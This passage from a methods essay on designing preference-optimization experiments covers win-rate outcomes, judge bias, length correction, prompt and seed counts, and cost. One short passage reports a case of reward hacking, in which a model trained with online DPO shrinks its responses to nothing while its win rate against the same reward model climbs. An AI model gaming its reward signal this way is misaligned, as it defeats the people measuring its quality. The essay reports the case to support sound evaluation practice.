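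In the third row, the predicted lead over iterative DPO is small or zero because iterative DPO also learns from win rates against the current policy. Iterative DPO should fall behind only where its updates are less stable.

In the last row, the game run may lead by a wide margin at some penalty settings, but the lead disappears once the other run has moved equally far. The off-policy handicap could also turn a tie in the last column into a small lead, so that column is the least reliable.

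Real results will probably fall between the rows. Suppose that attackers win 58% of comparisons against the game run and 68% against the frozen run when preferences contain cycles, and 56% and 59% when they don't. The moving opponent then lowers the attackers' win rate by 10 points with cycles and 3 without, so 7 points of the reduction depend on cycles. The other 3 would come from more informative comparisons or another benefit that doesn't require cycles.

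### Choosing outcomes that fit the claim

The main outcome should be the win rate of an attacker trained to beat each policy, with the training oracle as judge and the same attack budget for every run. A Nash policy's guarantee concerns the worst opponent under that oracle. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard can't test this guarantee because they use fixed opponents and outside judges.

Adding a grid of comparisons between the runs takes fewer resources, since eight runs make only 28 pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) includes such a grid for models trained with several losses, including IPO. Its grid contains two independent judgments of each pair, so the two win rates for a pair don't add up to exactly 100%, and the discrepancy shows how noisy the judge is. The lowest win rate in a policy's row tends to underestimate its true worst case. If a policy's true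 win rate is 50% against all seven rivals, the lowest of seven independent measurements on 805 prompts will average about 47.6%. Researchers can avoid this bias by finding the worst opponent on half of the prompts and measuring the win rate on the other half.

An independent judge is still necessary, because a policy can exploit the training oracle's errors. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained with online DPO, and the same safety reward model both labeled the pairs and judged the result. In a sample of 16 responses, the average length fell from 206 characters to zero. By that point, the model's win rate against its starting version had passed 70%.

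In a less extreme case, Huang and colleagues had a person judge 500 pairs of AlpacaEval responses that GPT-4o-mini had also judged. The two judges disagreed on 58 pairs (11.6%), but their win rates were 54.6% and 55.8% because the disagreements almost cancelled out. If the person had favoured the same side in all 58, the win rates would have been 11.6 points apart. Disagreements are less likely to cancel out when one method has a distinctive style that one of the judges likes.

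The choice of judge also affects the size of a lead. Huang and colleagues' full method beat SPPO with a Bradley-Terry oracle by 1.3 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 0.9 with GPT-4.1 and 3.1 with GPT-5-mini. They take the consistent ranking as a sign of robustness. It does suggest that the ranking is robust to the choice of judge, but it doesn't show that new training runs would give the same ranking, because all three judges evaluated the same trained models.

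Length is the best-known stylistic bias. In the same study, switching SPPO's oracle from the Bradley-Terry model to the full HRC model had these effects on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Oracles trained from | Change in raw win rate | Change after length correction | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.3 | +0.1 | +4% |
| Gemma-2B | +5.2 | +2.9 | +7% |

In the first row, the benefit of an oracle that can represent cycles disappears once the score corrects for length. A corrected score is a sensible measure of quality, but it isn't a win rate in the game that the policy trained on, so the Nash guarantee doesn't apply to it. Researchers who consider length a bias should correct the oracle before training, so that all runs optimize for the preferences that the evaluation measures. They should also report response lengths and at least one test of general ability.

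### How many prompts?

With 805 prompts, a win rate near 40% has a standard error of

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 805) = 0.017, or 1.7 points.

The standard error is 2.4 points for the difference between two independent runs and 3.5 points for an interaction among four. An interaction must therefore reach almost 7 points to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The 4.8-point interaction in the INPO study is well below that.

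To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ between two runs with separate sets of prompts, each run needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

prompts, where p is the typical win rate. For p = 0.4 and δ = 0.02, this gives about 9,400. Detecting a 2-point interaction takes twice as many in each of the four runs.

Using the same prompts for every run lowers these numbers. Prompts that two runs both win or both lose don't affect the difference between them, so only prompts with different outcomes add noise. If the outcomes were independent, they would differ on 48% of prompts. If the two runs find the same prompts easy or hard and differ on only 24%, the required number of prompts falls by half, to about 4,700.

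The choice of prompts can help much more. Suppose one prompt in ten has cyclic preferences and the game objective gains 10 points on those prompts and nothing on the rest. The average gain is 1 point, and detecting it would take about 39,000 prompts per run at a win rate near 50%. On the cyclic prompts alone, about 390 would be enough. Because the oracle is a model with known probabilities, researchers can look for prompts where the starting model's samples have no Condorcet winner. They should fix this list before training and report results for ordinary prompts separately. Difficulty matters too, since Gorbatovski and colleagues found that losses differ mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

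### How many training runs?

Testing on more prompts gives a more precise score for one trained model, but it doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Runs of the same method with different random seeds produce different models, because the seed determines the order of the data, the responses that the policy samples, and sometimes the initial values of added weights.

Published estimates of this variation differ widely. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points for DPO and a variant of it. *QLPO* (2026) reports 0.4 to 0.7 points for two reinforcement learning methods, averaged over five benchmarks. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO five times and got a standard deviation of 2.3 points on mathematics problems. The largest estimate comes from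 supervised fine-tuning in Greek. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, changed only the seed between runs of one configuration and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

Oh and colleagues' study is the closest to the experiment proposed here, because it used online DPO and measured win rates. They report results with randomly chosen pairs for 27 combinations of task, judge and model, each with three seeds.

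| Study | Training | Seeds | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* | DPO and a variant | 3 | 0.3–0.5 |
| *QLPO* | Reinforcement learning | 3 | 0.4–0.7 |
| Li | DPO, 1.5 billion parameters | 5 | 2.3 |
| Oh and colleagues | Online DPO | 3 | Median of 2.9, above 10 in 6 of 27 cases |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | 4.4 |

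The Greek result may overstate the problem for preference optimization. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), DPO varied less between seeds than supervised fine-tuning on all three models tested. In a separate part of Li's study, DPO at the same model size had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points over three seeds. But these estimates are imprecise, because with three seeds the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured value.

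The variation also doesn't always follow a bell curve. In the Greek experiment, two runs almost tied and the third scored far lower. Oh and colleagues attribute some of their largest deviations to individual seeds whose training collapsed. Researchers should therefore publish every seed's score and count collapses separately, since an average may not show whether a method is slightly worse or occasionally fails.

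Detecting an interaction of size Δ with 80% power takes about 31(s/Δ)² runs in each of the four cells, even with unlimited prompts, where s is the standard deviation between seeds. Detecting a difference of the same size between two methods takes half as many runs per method.

| Deviation between seeds | 5-point difference | 5-point interaction | 10-point interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
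| 2.9 | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| 4.4 | 13 | 25 | 7 |

Small experiments need a few more runs than this, because they also have to estimate s. A single run per cell would give no estimate of s, so even the top row needs repeated runs.

In the invented example, the standard error of the 7-point interaction depends on both the number of seeds and the number of prompts. With one run per cell, 805 prompts and a standard deviation of 2.9 points between seeds, the standard error is about 6.7 points, so the result would be very weak evidence of an interaction. With five runs per cell and 3,000 prompts, it falls to about 3.2 points, which makes the interaction barely significant.

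Some precautions take almost no extra work. Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) does when it measures seed noise, smooths out fluctuations late in training. Researchers should also check that runs with different seeds differ. Li found that a software bug had kept the seed from reaching the component that shuffles the data, so the supposed repeats were identical.

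Comparing two methods within each seed can remove variation they share. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) calculated DPO's gain this way over five seeds, subtracting each seed's score before DPO from its score after. Pairing by seed will help less in the eight-run experiment, because runs that sample their own responses soon diverge even if they start with the same seed.

In the table of predictions, "tie" should mean that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within a margin chosen beforehand, such as 3 points either way. The lack of a significant difference is not enough to show a tie. Li compared 19 variants, including the IPO and SPPO losses on a fixed dataset, with DPO, and none was significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. But even the best variant's lead of 4.1 points was not significant, so the study could easily have missed a real difference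 of 2 or 3 points.

### Is it worth the cost?

Training eight configurations at three penalty strengths takes 24 runs. Repeating each configuration at its chosen strength with four more seeds adds 32, for 56 in total. That seems like too many for an academic group. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they needed 11 seeds per arm for their largest effect, but they didn't have the resources to run that many.

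With two verdicts per prompt, the 56 runs need 6.7 million oracle queries, about as many as ten runs of INPO's published recipe. Training and sampling take more computing than this labelling, but Li completed about 240 runs in roughly 235 hours of computing on H100 processors. Most of those runs were short and didn't have to sample new responses, so the eight-run experiment would need considerably more computing per run.

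Researchers can also work in stages, starting with the four runs that vary the opponent and whether preferences are cyclic. If a moving opponent helps no more with cycles than without them, and the interval is narrow enough to rule out a useful effect, these runs answer the question about cyclic preferences for that model and oracle. The other four runs are needed only to explain any remaining lead.

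Using a much smaller model is a riskier way to save money. In Li's main comparison, SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference policy, came last among the preference methods at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. Li attributes the reversal to scale rather than to the cheaper training method used for the larger model, citing a two-by-two comparison of model size and training method. But full training of the 7-billion-parameter model was too expensive, so the comparison includes only the cheaper method at that size and can't show whether the two training methods would also differ there. Leaving out an expensive cell saves money but makes it impossible to estimate the interaction between the factors, which is why a complete experiment needs all four central runs.

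### Should components that belong together be separated?

A method's designers may object that its parts were never meant to work alone. For instance, Zhang and colleagues call sampling from the current policy crucial to INPO's loss, so running that loss on another method's pairs would test a combination that nobody recommends.

The third response answers this objection, since the squared loss then has the correct target for any candidates. More generally, if two components work only in combination, a factorial experiment shows this as an interaction. Comparing two complete recipes can't show whether their parts depend on each other, so someone who believes they do has a reason to want the extra runs.

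The objection is stronger for hyperparameters, because a learning rate chosen for the full game-based method may be wrong once the loss or reference policy changes. The removed component would then look more valuable than it is, so each cell needs its own tuning. Some combinations may still fail at every setting. Researchers should report those failures and leave those cells out of any average effect.

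A developer choosing a training method for a product may not care which component produces the improvement. They should compare the best available version of iterative DPO with the best game-based method at equal total cost, using several seeds for each. If the game-based method wins, they have good reason to use it, even if the improvement comes entirely from the reference policy.
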